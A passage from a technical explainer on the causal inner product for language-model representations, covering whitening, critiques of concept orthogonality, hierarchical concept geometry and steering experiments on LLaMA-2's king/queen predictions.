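The theorem also assumes that, for each concept W, there are d − 1 other concepts that are causally separable from W and whose directions, together with γ̄_W, form a basis of the space. A basis is a set of d vectors that can be combined in exactly one way to produce any vector in the space. This ensures that only one steering direction meets the conditions. In the toy model, one other concept is enough, because only vectors on the line through (1, −1) are orthogonal to capitalization. LLaMA-2 requires 4,095 other concepts, but the 2023 experiments used 27 in total. Even if the other 26 were all causally separable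 from male⇒female, they would leave a space of at least 4,070 dimensions to choose from. Most vectors in that space could still change untested concepts.

### From orthogonality to a covariance matrix

In principle, one could estimate the directions of thousands of concepts and solve for an M that makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Park and colleagues considered this infeasible because it takes too many concepts and each direction is hard to estimate. They looked instead for a property of the vocabulary that they could use in place of the missing concepts.

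Park and colleagues reasoned that knowing one concept in a randomly chosen word is little help in guessing another. Knowing that a word is French, for example, hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. Assumption 3.3 states this formally: if W and Z are causally separable concepts with steering vectors λ̄_W and λ̄_Z, and γ is the vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, then λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ are independent. Uniform sampling gives rare tokens the same weight as common ones. They avoided sampling from ordinary text because concepts can be correlated there.

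The proof requires only that the two scores be uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence. In the toy model, the gender steering vector (1, −1) gives the five tokens scores of 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6, in table order. The vector (0, 1), which changes capitalization but not gender, gives 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0.5. The two lists have zero covariance, so they are uncorrelated, but they are not independent because a gender score of 6 always comes with a capitalization score of 0.5.

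Theorem 3.4 combines the assumption with the definition. It supposes that a causal inner product exists and that there are d concepts, all causally separable from one another, whose directions form a basis. Let G be the matrix with these directions as its columns, each scaled to length 1 under the causal inner product. The derivation then has four steps:

1. The columns of G are orthogonal and have length 1, so GᵀMG = I. Rearranging gives M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
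2. By Theorem 3.2, the steering vectors are the columns of MG. Their scores on a random token are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix of the scores, GᵀM Cov(γ) MG, has zeros off the diagonal. Call this matrix D⁻¹.
3. From step 1, MG is the inverse of Gᵀ. Substituting this into step 2 gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ, or equivalently GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D.
4. If D is the identity matrix, step 3 becomes Cov(γ) = GGᵀ, which equals M⁻¹ by step 1. So M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

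The inner product that Park and colleagues used is therefore

⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

Computing the causal inner product requires no list of concepts and no texts. One subtracts the average token vector from every row of the matrix of token vectors to get C, then computes CᵀC/n, where n is the number of tokens, and inverts it. For LLaMA-2, this means inverting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

### The calculation in the toy model

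The covariance matrix of the five token vectors has rows (5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2). Its determinant is 5 × 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.96, so

Cov(γ)⁻¹ = (1/0.96) × [[0.2, −0.2], [−0.2, 5]] ≈ [[0.208, −0.208], [−0.208, 5.208]].

Multiplying this by the gender step (2, 0) gives (0.417, −0.417), which is proportional to (1, −1). Its dot product with the capitalization step (1, 1) is zero, so the two steps are orthogonal under the estimated causal inner product, although their cosine under the ordinary dot product is 0.71. The same calculation for capitalization gives the steering vector (0, 5), which leaves gender unchanged.

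This result is exact because of where the neutral token is. If it were at (6.5, 1) instead of (6.5, 0.5), the gender and capitalization steps would not change, and neither would the vector that changes only gender. But the covariance matrix would have rows (5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.24), and its inverse would put the two steps 111 degrees apart. The estimated gender steering vector would be proportional to (1, −2.5). It would lower the log-odds of "King" against "king" by 1.5 for every increase of 2 in the log-odds of "queen" against "king". The scores for the two concepts would be correlated across the vocabulary, so Assumption 3.3 would fail. One token among 32,000 would have much less influence, but a real vocabulary also contains thousands of word fragments, and each counts as much as a whole word.

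Park and colleagues checked the assumption on all 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-2. The scores for male⇒female and English⇒French were uncorrelated, while those for two related verb concepts, from "accept" to "accepts" and from "add" to "adding", were correlated. With steering vectors of the form Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, the covariance of two concepts' scores equals their inner product, γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z, so the test is a useful check on the calculation but adds nothing to a measurement of the angle. Whether small inner products reflect meaning is a separate empirical question.

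### The unprincipled choice of D

The matrix D is diagonal with positive entries, which the theory does not determine. A symmetric matrix with d rows has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, and making d directions mutually orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions, so d numbers remain free (4,096 for LLaMA-2). Park and colleagues wrote that they had no principle for choosing D and used D = I in their experiments.

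Each entry of D⁻¹ is the variance of one concept's scores across the vocabulary. Setting D = I therefore measures every concept in units of its own spread. In the toy model, this gives the gender step a length of 0.91 and the capitalization step a length of 2.24. The gender step is shorter mainly because the neutral token, which has no gender, has a gender score of 6, which increases the spread of the gender scores.

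The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) is also a causal inner product for the toy model. It corresponds to a D⁻¹ with 4.8 and 0.2 on the diagonal, and it gives the gender and capitalization steps lengths of 2 and 1. The steps are orthogonal under both this inner product and the one with D = I, and the steering directions for both concepts are the same, but other angles differ. The step from "king" to "Queen", which changes both concepts, is 68 degrees from the gender step under D = I and 27 degrees under this inner product.

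If the assumptions of Theorem 3.4 hold, D = I makes the d basis concepts orthogonal and gives the right steering direction for each. But the angle between two directions that mix several basis concepts depends on D, so a cosine of 0.4 between two overlapping concepts has no unique meaning. In practice, D = I is also the only choice, up to a constant factor, that doesn't require knowing the basis concepts first.

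The resulting inner product has an advantage over the dot product that does not depend on these assumptions. If we replace γ by Aγ + β, the covariance matrix becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and

(Au)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Av) = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

Angles measured this way are the same in all equivalent coordinate systems, as long as one recomputes the covariance in each. A covariance that weights the tokens differently would also have this property, so the property alone does not justify choosing Cov(γ)⁻¹ over the alternatives. The 2026 paper, for example, weights tokens by the model's current prediction. The justification for equal weights depends entirely on Assumption 3.3.

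### Whitening

Many researchers apply the same inner product by changing the coordinates instead of the formula for angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for instance, gives an equivalent form that multiplies every token vector by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), the matrix whose square is the inverse covariance. This is whitening. The transformed vectors have the identity matrix as their covariance, and their ordinary dot product equals the causal inner product of the original vectors:

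(Cov(γ)^(−1/2) u)·(Cov(γ)^(−1/2) v) = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

In the toy model, whitening turns the gender step into (0.90, −0.15) and the capitalization step into (0.37, 2.20), which are orthogonal. Context vectors are multiplied by the inverse transpose of the matrix used for token vectors. This inverse transpose is Cov(γ)^(1/2), and it also turns the gender steering vector (0.417, −0.417) into (0.90, −0.15). The concept direction and the steering vector are therefore identical after whitening, so the concept direction can be added to a whitened context vector. Park and colleagues call this the unification of the two representations. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) starts from such a shared space to describe a concept by several attributes at once, such as "can fly" and "has feathers" for birds.

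Published versions of whitening differ in ways that affect the angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) follows the 2023 method closely. It subtracts the average token vector and computes the covariance from all 256,128 tokens of a Gemma model, although it analyses only tokens that match entries in the lexical database WordNet. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) does not subtract the average, and it adds a small constant, called a ridge term, to the diagonal of the covariance matrix before inverting it.

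Leaving out the subtraction makes the result depend on the origin of the token space, which is arbitrary. In the toy model, this would put the gender and capitalization steps 120 degrees apart instead of 90. The effect in a real model depends on how far the average token vector is from the origin. A ridge term prevents the inverse from magnifying directions in which the tokens hardly vary, but it treats all coordinates alike, so the result again depends partly on the coordinate system. *Concepts Whisper* also used whitening to carry concept vectors from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, it found no measurable benefit from the particular directions along which whitening rescales the space.

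The inner product also depends on which vectors one whitens. Cain recommends whitening as a standard choice of coordinates, but uses the spread of a network's hidden vectors over a dataset, so the angles depend on the dataset. Park and colleagues use the spread of token vectors over the vocabulary. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) also works with internal vectors that vary with the input, but its "atomic inner product" is based on a different principle. It makes the basic units of a model's representations, called atoms, orthogonal to one another, whether or not they correspond to concepts with word pairs.

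*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares the ordinary length of a difference δ between context vectors with its length after whitening, √(δᵀCov(γ)δ), where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors. The whitened length is the standard deviation, over all tokens, of the logit changes from adding δ. Among all vectors that raise λ·γ̄_W by a given amount, the one with the smallest whitened length is proportional to Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, the steering vector from Theorem 3.2 with D = I.

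This gives a reason to use that vector even if no causal inner product exists. The vector achieves the intended change in the log-odds with the smallest variance in logit changes across the vocabulary. In the toy model, (1, 0) and (1, −1) both raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2. The standard deviation of the logit changes is 2.24 for the first and 2.19 for the second. The difference is small because the neutral token dominates both figures. Its logit rises by 6.5 in one case and 6 in the other, and the standard deviation gives it the same weight as "king" even though its probability is only 0.0007.

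## Testing whether orthogonality reflects meaning

The formula Cov(γ)⁻¹ depends on an assumption about the vocabulary, so only measurements can establish whether it makes causally separable concepts orthogonal in a real model. In 2023, Park and colleagues published heatmaps in which such concepts were mostly orthogonal. Critics later found similar orthogonality between categories of random words.

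### Heatmaps for two models

Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B and plotted the absolute value of the causal inner product for each of the 351 pairs. Each direction has length 1, so the values run from 0 for orthogonal directions to 1 for parallel ones.

Most values were close to 0. The larger ones were mostly between concepts of the same kind. They form blocks because the heatmap lists similar concepts together. The first ten concern verbs and the last four concern languages. Capitalization overlapped with English⇒French and the concepts involving German, but not with French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggested that this may be because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters.

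The researchers repeated the measurement with the dot product and were surprised that it also made most causally separable concepts orthogonal in LLaMA-2. The causal inner product still did better in two respects. Under the dot product, frequent⇒infrequent overlapped with many concepts it should be separable from, and the causal inner product made these overlaps much smaller. The dot product also gave English⇒French little overlap with the other language concepts. The causal inner product gave it a large overlap with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, but almost none with German⇒Spanish, which doesn't involve French.

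The two products differed far more in Gemma-2B, a newer open model from Google. The causal inner product gave much the same results as before, but the dot product no longer reflected the meanings of the concepts.

If token vectors varied equally in all directions, Cov(γ) would be a multiple of the identity and the two inner products would give the same angles. Park and colleagues suggested that LLaMA-2 may come close to this because of its initialization or some implicit bias of the training algorithm. They noted that Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, which may make the origin of the token space meaningful. Moving the origin doesn't change concept directions, so the origin alone can't be the explanation. But sharing the vectors may also change how they spread out, which does affect the angles.

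### Why the dot product might work

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues proposed an explanation for the LLaMA-2 result in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their simplified model of language, a set of yes/no concepts determines the next token. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

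Suppose we change a context so that it also determines capitalization, which is unrelated to gender. The odds of "queen" against "king" should stay the same. The logarithm of these odds is the dot product of the context vector with the gender step, so the change in the context vector must be orthogonal to the gender step. Jiang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified part of the training problem, that gradient descent makes the context change for a concept parallel to the token step for the same concept. If this holds for capitalization, the capitalization step is orthogonal to the gender step under the dot product.

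They warn that these conditions can fail in real language models, and the theory doesn't explain why the dot product fails in Gemma. Their simulations also weaken the link between orthogonality and meaning, because with enough dimensions the simulated concepts were nearly orthogonal whether or not they depended on one another.

### Extending the method to hierarchies

All 27 concepts have counterfactual pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to concepts such as "animal", which have members but no opposite. It treats such a concept as a set of tokens. One concept is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's, as the set for "mammal" lies inside the set for "animal".

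After whitening the token vectors, Park and colleagues look for a vector ℓ for each concept that raises the probability of the concept without changing the odds between its members. For example, adding ℓ_animal to a context vector should not make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". The logits of the two words must therefore rise by the same amount, so every animal word must have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero with ℓ_animal. The researchers scale ℓ_animal so that its dot product with each animal word equals its squared length.

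Right angles follow from this. Steering towards animals should leave the odds of mammals against birds unchanged, so ℓ_animal is orthogonal to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. Similarly,

ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular vector for what distinguishes mammals from other animals. The vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish are the corners of a tetrahedron.

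Park and colleagues tested the theory in Gemma-2B on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and projected the remaining words onto it. For most noun categories, the remaining words had projections near the predicted value, and random words had projections near zero. The method requires single tokens, so it can't handle a relation such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out.

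### The same geometry from nonsense

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which its authors presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, challenges both the 2023 and the 2024 work. The critics ran the published code for hierarchies on three kinds of data that should not, in their view, have produced the same geometry:

- They had ChatGPT list words for emotions. The joy words were scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites.
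- They made up five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. These showed the same right angles as the animal categories and also formed a polytope.
- They replaced Gemma's token vectors with random, untrained ones. The right angles and polytopes remained.

A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, a shorter version of the critique, objected that words ChatGPT picks "at random" may not be random enough. That objection does not apply to the untrained vectors.

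The critics explain the results with a small example. Suppose six tokens have orthogonal vectors of length 1. Put three of them in a category and one of those three in a subcategory, for no reason at all. If we represent each group by its average vector, the dot product of the two averages is 1/3, and so is the squared length of the category's average. The category vector is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the subcategory and the category, exactly as in the equation for mammals and animals. (The critics add the vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks this equation. Averaging repairs the example.)

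A real model has more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal. But the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The standard deviation is 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, and 0.016 for LLaMA-2-7B. The critics conclude that we should expect near-orthogonality by default.

### Why whitening strengthens the argument

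The 1/√d calculation assumes that vectors point evenly in all directions, which real token vectors do not. Whitening brings them closer to this assumption. Let u and v be the differences between two independently chosen random pairs of tokens, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of such differences. The average of (u·v)² is tr(Σ²), where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries, and the average squared length of u or v is tr(Σ). A typical cosine therefore has a size of roughly

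√tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ).

This ratio is smallest, at 1/√d, when Σ is a multiple of the identity. Whitening produces such a covariance, so by this measure no other inner product makes random differences more nearly orthogonal than Cov(γ)⁻¹ does.

A single dominant direction is enough to make the dot product unreliable. If one direction accounts for half of the total variance, the ratio is at least 0.5, even for unrelated words. This may have happened in Gemma. If so, whitening would have cleaned up the heatmap for almost any 27 unrelated lists of words, and the contrast with the dot product would be weak evidence that the causal inner product reflects meaning.

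The definition of a causal inner product doesn't rule this out, because it places no requirement on related concepts. The critics note that an inner product could make all distinct concepts orthogonal and still satisfy the definition.

### What the critique leaves standing

Given this critique, we can't infer from a near-zero inner product that the model represents two concepts independently. But the critique doesn't count against concept directions themselves. The steps from "king" to "queen" and from "actor" to "actress" have no token in common, so by default they should be almost orthogonal too, yet the leave-one-out test found that the pairs for 26 of the 27 concepts were aligned. Large inner products are harder to obtain by default than near-zero ones.

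The blocks in the heatmap may not reflect meaning, because shared words can also produce them. The first six concepts are the steps between four forms of a verb, such as "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". These steps are like the six edges of a tetrahedron with a verb form at each corner. If the average vectors for the four forms were orthogonal and equally long, two edges that met at a corner would have a cosine of 0.5 and two opposite edges would have a cosine of 0. Twelve of the fifteen pairs of edges meet at a corner, so the heatmap would show a bright block. Four lists of random words would give the same block if each list supplied the words for all the edges at its corner. If two concepts share only a fraction s of the words at their common corner, the expected cosine for random words is s/2.

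The language block has the same pattern. English⇒French overlaps with the two concepts that also involve French and is orthogonal to the one that doesn't. Park and colleagues took this as evidence for the causal inner product, but some of the overlap may come from French words that appear in more than one list. The overlap between capitalization and the language concepts is better evidence, because a list of pairs like "always" and "Always" probably shares few words with a list like "ami" and "Freund". With random token vectors, these two directions would have a cosine of about 0.016.

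Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality, so they concentrate on the exceptions. Among their 31 concepts, most pairs of language contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, and they report that the exceptions follow known relationships between languages. But exceptions also occurred for languages that are poorly represented in the models, so relatedness is not the only possible cause. They also found that the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron, which is weak evidence on its own because nonsense categories form polytopes too. The distances within the tetrahedron are more informative, because linguistically closer languages were nearer to each other.

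### The reply and the new controls

Park, the first author of both papers, answered the critique online. The critics had plotted joy words without estimating a vector for joy. Park used their word lists to estimate one and found that its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, ten times the 0.022 expected for random directions in Gemma. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, so those two vectors were not orthogonal either.

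Another version of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes the claim about individual joy words instead. But the 2024 theory also predicts a value near zero for any word that isn't about sadness, whether it's "delight" or "table". In that theory, the difference between the joy and sadness vectors gives the direction that puts the two emotions at opposite ends. The emotion test is therefore the weakest of the three, but the nonsense categories and untrained vectors remain a serious problem for the original plots.

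Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and added several to a revised version of the 2024 paper. All of them use the cosine between a parent vector, such as ℓ_animal, and the child's vector minus the parent's, such as ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. The theory predicts that this cosine is zero.

The first control pairs each child with a random parent, and the cosines are then no longer zero. High dimension alone therefore doesn't explain the orthogonality, but the test is easy to pass because the cosine compares the parent vector with the child minus that same parent. Even if a child and a random parent are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine is −0.71.

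Another control shuffles the vocabulary, so that each word gets some other word's vector. The "mammal" category might now contain the vectors of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the "animal" category might contain those three plus the vectors of "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained, as in the example with six tokens, because including the child category's words in the parent category is enough to produce them.

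To remove this effect, Park and colleagues split the words so that the child and parent vectors no longer came from nested sets. The right angles remained with the real vocabulary but disappeared with the shuffled one. This is the best evidence that the hierarchical geometry depends on what the words mean, because the two conditions differ only in which vector belongs to which word.

### An explanation from word statistics

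Even if the geometry reflects meaning, it may not reflect anything specific to how a language model works. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart derive this geometry from how often words appear near each other in text. They found that words closer together in the WordNet hierarchy co-occur more often, and that the average effect falls roughly exponentially with distance.

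They used this to predict the principal components of word vectors, which are the directions of greatest variation. In an idealized tree, one component has the same sign for every word. The next separates the broadest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate finer branches, such as birds and fish. They confirmed this pattern in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence alone. In Gemma-2B, the leading components also matched the predictions much better than with shuffled labels.

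Nava and Wyart then applied the parent–child test to artificial vectors built from their fitted co-occurrence curve. The cosines were close to zero, as in Gemma, though not exactly zero even without noise. They used a random parent as the baseline and estimated each concept from an independently chosen 70% of its words. On average, 70% of a child's chosen words would also be in the parent's sample, so shared words may account for part of this result.

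Nava and Wyart's main conclusions about the principal components hold with and without whitening, which counts against the view that whitening creates all of the structure. Park and colleagues derived right angles from the requirement that steering towards one concept should leave others unchanged, but Nava and Wyart get approximate right angles from word statistics without that requirement. Right angles alone are therefore not evidence that the model uses the directions to control concepts independently.

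### What whitening does to lengths

Whitening also changes which directions contribute most to a vector's length, and therefore to its cosines. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, studied this in models that turn images and captions into vectors. In one version of CLIP, a widely used example, the 95 strongest of 768 directions accounted for 66% of the average squared length of image vectors before whitening and 12% afterwards. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the share of these 95 falls to 95/768, and the many weaker directions together contribute most of the squared length.

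The identity also holds for token vectors, although the percentages for CLIP don't. After whitening, the strongest tenth of LLaMA-2's directions accounts for a tenth of the average squared length of its token vectors, regardless of its share before. If the weaker directions contain mostly noise, whitening also amplifies that noise in the estimated concept directions.

Noise in estimated directions pulls their cosines towards zero. If half the squared length of each estimate is noise unrelated to the other direction, a true cosine of 0.6 would come out as 0.3. This matters most for concepts with few word pairs, such as pronoun⇒possessive.

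Ahnouch and Elaachak also found that some published evidence about whitened vectors was circular. Other researchers had compared the measured spread of the vectors' lengths with a supposedly theoretical value. That value could be derived algebraically from the measured average length, so the two would have agreed for any data. Ahnouch and Elaachak instead compared the real vectors with artificial Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance. The lengths of the real image vectors varied about six times as much as those of the artificial ones. Comparison with a matched baseline can therefore reveal real structure as well as expose a false result.

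### Controls for a careful test

A better version of the 2023 heatmap would need at least the following:

1. *A shuffled vocabulary.* Reassign the token vectors to words at random, estimate all the directions again from the same lists, and repeat this many times. Shuffling keeps the mean and covariance exactly the same, along with the sizes of the lists and the words they share. If no two lists had a word in common, chance cosines in LLaMA-2 would have a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the largest of 351 would be around 0.05. A cosine of 0.08 would then be clear evidence of overlap, although it would look like zero on a heatmap.
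2. *Separate words for each direction.* French⇒German and French⇒Spanish should use different French words. If they still overlap, shared tokens are not the reason.
3. *A measure of noise.* Estimate each direction twice, from separate halves of its word pairs. If the two estimates barely agree, a small cosine with another concept is weak evidence that the concepts are separable.
4. *Predictions about related concepts.* Decide in advance which pairs should overlap and which should not, and score both. An inner product that makes everything orthogonal should fail.
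5. *The same tests for the dot product, in several models.* Each inner product needs its own shuffled baseline, because the typical cosine between unrelated directions can be much larger under the dot product.

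## Steering with the causal inner product and reading the result in logits

The causal inner product measures angles and can also turn a concept direction into a steering vector. In 2023 Park and colleagues proved how adding such a vector affects the choice between two words. They then tested this result on LLaMA-2 in contexts where the most likely next word was "king".

### Defining the steering vector

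Park and colleagues defined the steering vector by comparing contexts. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," should lead to different predictions about gender but the same predictions about everything else. Let λ₀ and λ₁ be the context vectors of such a pair. Definition 2.3 requires that

P(W = 1 | λ₁) > P(W = 1 | λ₀) and P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀)

for every concept Z that is causally separable from W. If λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of the same vector λ̄_W for all such pairs, then λ̄_W is the steering vector for W.

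Lemma 2.4 shows that this vector meets the two conditions already given for raising W and leaving Z alone:

λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0.

To prove the second part, suppose the next word is "king", "queen", "King" or "Queen". If we know the word is female, predicting capitalization means choosing between "queen" and "Queen". The condition on Z therefore requires the log-odds within this pair to be the same at λ₀ and λ₁. By the probe theorem, the log-odds differ by α(λ₁ − λ₀)·γ̄_Z, where α is the pair's positive factor, so (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ̄_Z must be zero. The same argument for W shows that (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ̄_W is positive, because the female words are more likely relative to the male ones at λ₁ than at λ₀.

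By definition, subtracting the context vectors of matched prompts should give a steering vector, but the researchers found it difficult to construct prompts that differed in only one concept. They instead got the concept direction from word pairs and used the causal inner product to convert it into a steering vector.

### What the theorem holds constant

Theorem 2.5 describes what happens when we add λ̄_W to a context vector with strength c. Write Y(w, z) for the word with the values w and z of the two concepts, so that Y(1, 0) is "queen" and Y(1, 1) is "Queen", and let λ_c = λ + cλ̄_W. Then the odds

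P(Y(W, 1) | λ_c) / P(Y(W, 0) | λ_c) stay the same for every c, while the odds

P(Y(1, Z) | λ_c) / P(Y(0, Z) | λ_c) increase with c.

The proof again uses the probe theorem. For a pair that differs in Z, steering changes the log-odds by cα λ̄_W·γ̄_Z, which is zero by Lemma 2.4. For a pair that differs in W, the change is cα λ̄_W·γ̄_W, which grows with c.

Park and colleagues state the theorem in terms of probabilities instead of odds, given that the next word is one of the pair. Under the theorem, steering therefore leaves the odds of "Queen" against "queen" constant, but it can change the probability of either word. If their probabilities fell from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.01 and 0.04, the odds would still be one to four. Similarly, the odds of "queen" against "king" can rise while both words become less likely.

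This condition is easy to omit from a summary. The 2023 paper describes the result in words as a change in the probability of the target concept, but not of off-target concepts. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, a poster about the paper by Park, Choe and Veitch, keeps part of the condition by stating that P(Z = 1 | W) is constant. Xiong omits the condition and defines a steering vector as one that leaves Pr(z) unchanged.

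For the four words alone, Xiong's version is also correct. If the concept directions hold exactly, the four token vectors form a parallelogram, so the odds of capitalization are the same for "king" as for "queen". Moving probability from one to the other therefore doesn't change the total share of capitalized words. This doesn't extend to the whole vocabulary, because steering can also move probability between these four words and the others.

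### The recipe

To steer a model towards a concept W with strength c:

1. Estimate the concept direction γ̄_W from word pairs and scale it to length 1 under the causal inner product.
2. Multiply it by the inverse covariance of the token vectors: λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W.
3. Run the model on a text to get the context vector λ, and replace it with λ + cλ̄_W.
4. Compute the logits from the new vector.

(Park and colleagues write α for the strength, but they also use that letter for the factor of a word pair.)

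With this scaling, a steering strength of c raises a pair's log-odds by c times the projection of its step (the difference between its two unembedding vectors) onto γ̄_W, measured with the causal inner product. After whitening, the step between two random tokens in LLaMA-2 has a typical length of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. If a pair's step has that length and a cosine of 0.15 with the concept direction, its projection is 13.5. A strength of 0.4, the highest used in the 2023 experiments, then raises the log-odds by 5.4, which multiplies the odds by more than 200. Across the whole vocabulary, though, the standard deviation of the logit changes is c, or 0.4 in this case.

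### The king and queen experiment

To test the theorem, the researchers chose the words "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen". They asked ChatGPT-4 for sentence fragments that "king" should complete, and kept the 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most likely next word. These contexts included "Long live the", "Arthur was a legendary" and "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the".

They added each steering vector to the 15 context vectors, raised the strength from 0 to 0.4, and plotted two logit differences:

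- log [P(queen)/P(king)], which should change when steering gender, and
- log [P(King)/P(king)], which should change when steering capitalization.

The plot shows each context as an arrow from its original position to its position at 0.4. The results matched the predictions. Steering along male⇒female raised the first difference and left the second about the same. The prediction was the reverse for lower⇒upper and no change in either difference for French⇒Spanish. An appendix repeats the plot for all 27 concepts.

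The number of contexts makes this look like more evidence than it is. Adding cλ̄_C for a concept C changes the first difference by

cλ̄_C·(γ(queen) − γ(king)),

which does not depend on λ. The change is therefore the same for "Long live the" as for "A male sovereign who reigns over a kingdom is a", although the second text states the ruler's sex. All 15 arrows for a steering vector must have the same length and direction, and only their starting points differ. We could calculate them from the token vectors without running the model on any text. For each of the 27 concepts, the plot contains two independent measurements, not thirty.

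These measurements are also causal inner products between a concept direction and the step for a single pair of words, so the critique of the heatmaps applies here too. Two unrelated directions in LLaMA-2 typically have a cosine of about 0.016 after whitening. With a step of length 90 and a strength of 0.4, this changes the log-odds by about 0.6, which would be hard to see on axes that run from −10 to 10. A steering vector made from random words would probably leave King/king almost unchanged as well. The small side effect is useful for steering whatever its cause, but it is weak evidence that the model represents gender and capitalization independently.

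The increase in queen/king may also come partly from how the direction was estimated. "King" and "queen" are the paper's standard example of a male⇒female pair. If they were among the 11 pairs used in the estimate, the step from "king" to "queen" would have a cosine of about 1/√11, or 0.30, with the estimated direction even if the pairs had nothing in common. That is enough to raise the log-odds by about 11 at a strength of 0.4. Male⇒female pairs did share a direction in the leave-one-out test, so some of the increase would probably remain if this pair were left out of the estimate, which would be a fairer test.

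French⇒Spanish was also an easy choice for the third concept, because it was the only language concept that didn't overlap with capitalization in the heatmap. Adding the steering vector for French⇒German should change the King/king logit difference to some extent. This would show a side effect that the main plot leaves out, but it would not contradict the theorem, which assumes that separable concepts have orthogonal directions.

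### The most likely words after steering

A rise in queen/king does not guarantee that the model will write "queen", because a third word could have a higher logit than either. Park and colleagues therefore also listed the five most likely next tokens at each strength of male⇒female steering. For "Long live the", the lists were:

| Strength c | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
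| 0 | king | King | Queen | queen | _ |
| 0.1 | Queen | queen | king | King | _ |
| 0.2 | queen | Queen | _ | lady | king |
| 0.3 | queen | Queen | lady | woman | women |
| 0.4 | queen | Queen | lady | woman | women |

The steering replaced male words with female ones. "Queen" and "queen" took the first two places at a strength of 0.1, and "king" left the top five at 0.3. "Lady", "woman" and "women" also appeared, although they are poor completions of "Long live the". The steering vector favours female words in general, and the theorem does not require the replacement for "king" to be another royal title. The underscore, which has no connection with gender, rose from fifth to third place at 0.2 as "king" and "King" fell.

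The table also departs slightly from the theory. "Queen" ranked above "queen" at strengths of 0 and 0.1, but below it from 0.2 onwards. Steering gender therefore changed the odds of "Queen" against "queen", which should stay constant under Theorem 2.5. The plot could not show this because it tracked capitalization only for "king". The change may have been tiny, since even a small change can reorder two tokens with nearly equal logits.

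Before steering, the model preferred "king" to "King" but "Queen" to "queen". If the step from lowercase to capitalized were an exact positive multiple of one direction for both words, the model would have to prefer the same capitalization for both. So the single direction is only an approximation, even for the words chosen to demonstrate it.

For "The prince matured and eventually became the", the change was slower:

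| Strength c | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | king | em | leader | r | King |
| 0.1 | king | em | r | leader | head |
| 0.2 | em | r | leader | king | queen |
| 0.3 | queen | em | r | leader | woman |
| 0.4 | queen | woman | lady | wife | em |

Park and colleagues explain that "em" and "r" are the beginnings of royal words such as "emperor", "ruler" and "royal". At 0.2, "em" was the most likely token, ahead of both "king" and "queen". We can't tell its gender from the token alone, because it could begin "emperor" or "empress". The next token would determine which, and the model would predict that token from a new context vector. The experiment steered only one prediction, so it doesn't show which word the model would have completed.

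In a third example, "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" never became the most likely token. The most likely token was "her" at 0.2 and "woman" at 0.3 and 0.4. Park and colleagues count "woman", "queen", "her" and "female" as signs that the most likely words reflect the concept. "Her" is doubtful because it was already in fourth place before steering, and because a pronoun makes little sense after "a", so it may have been the start of "hereditary". Since a token has one vector for all its uses, steering towards female words would raise "her" whether it was the pronoun or the start of a longer word.

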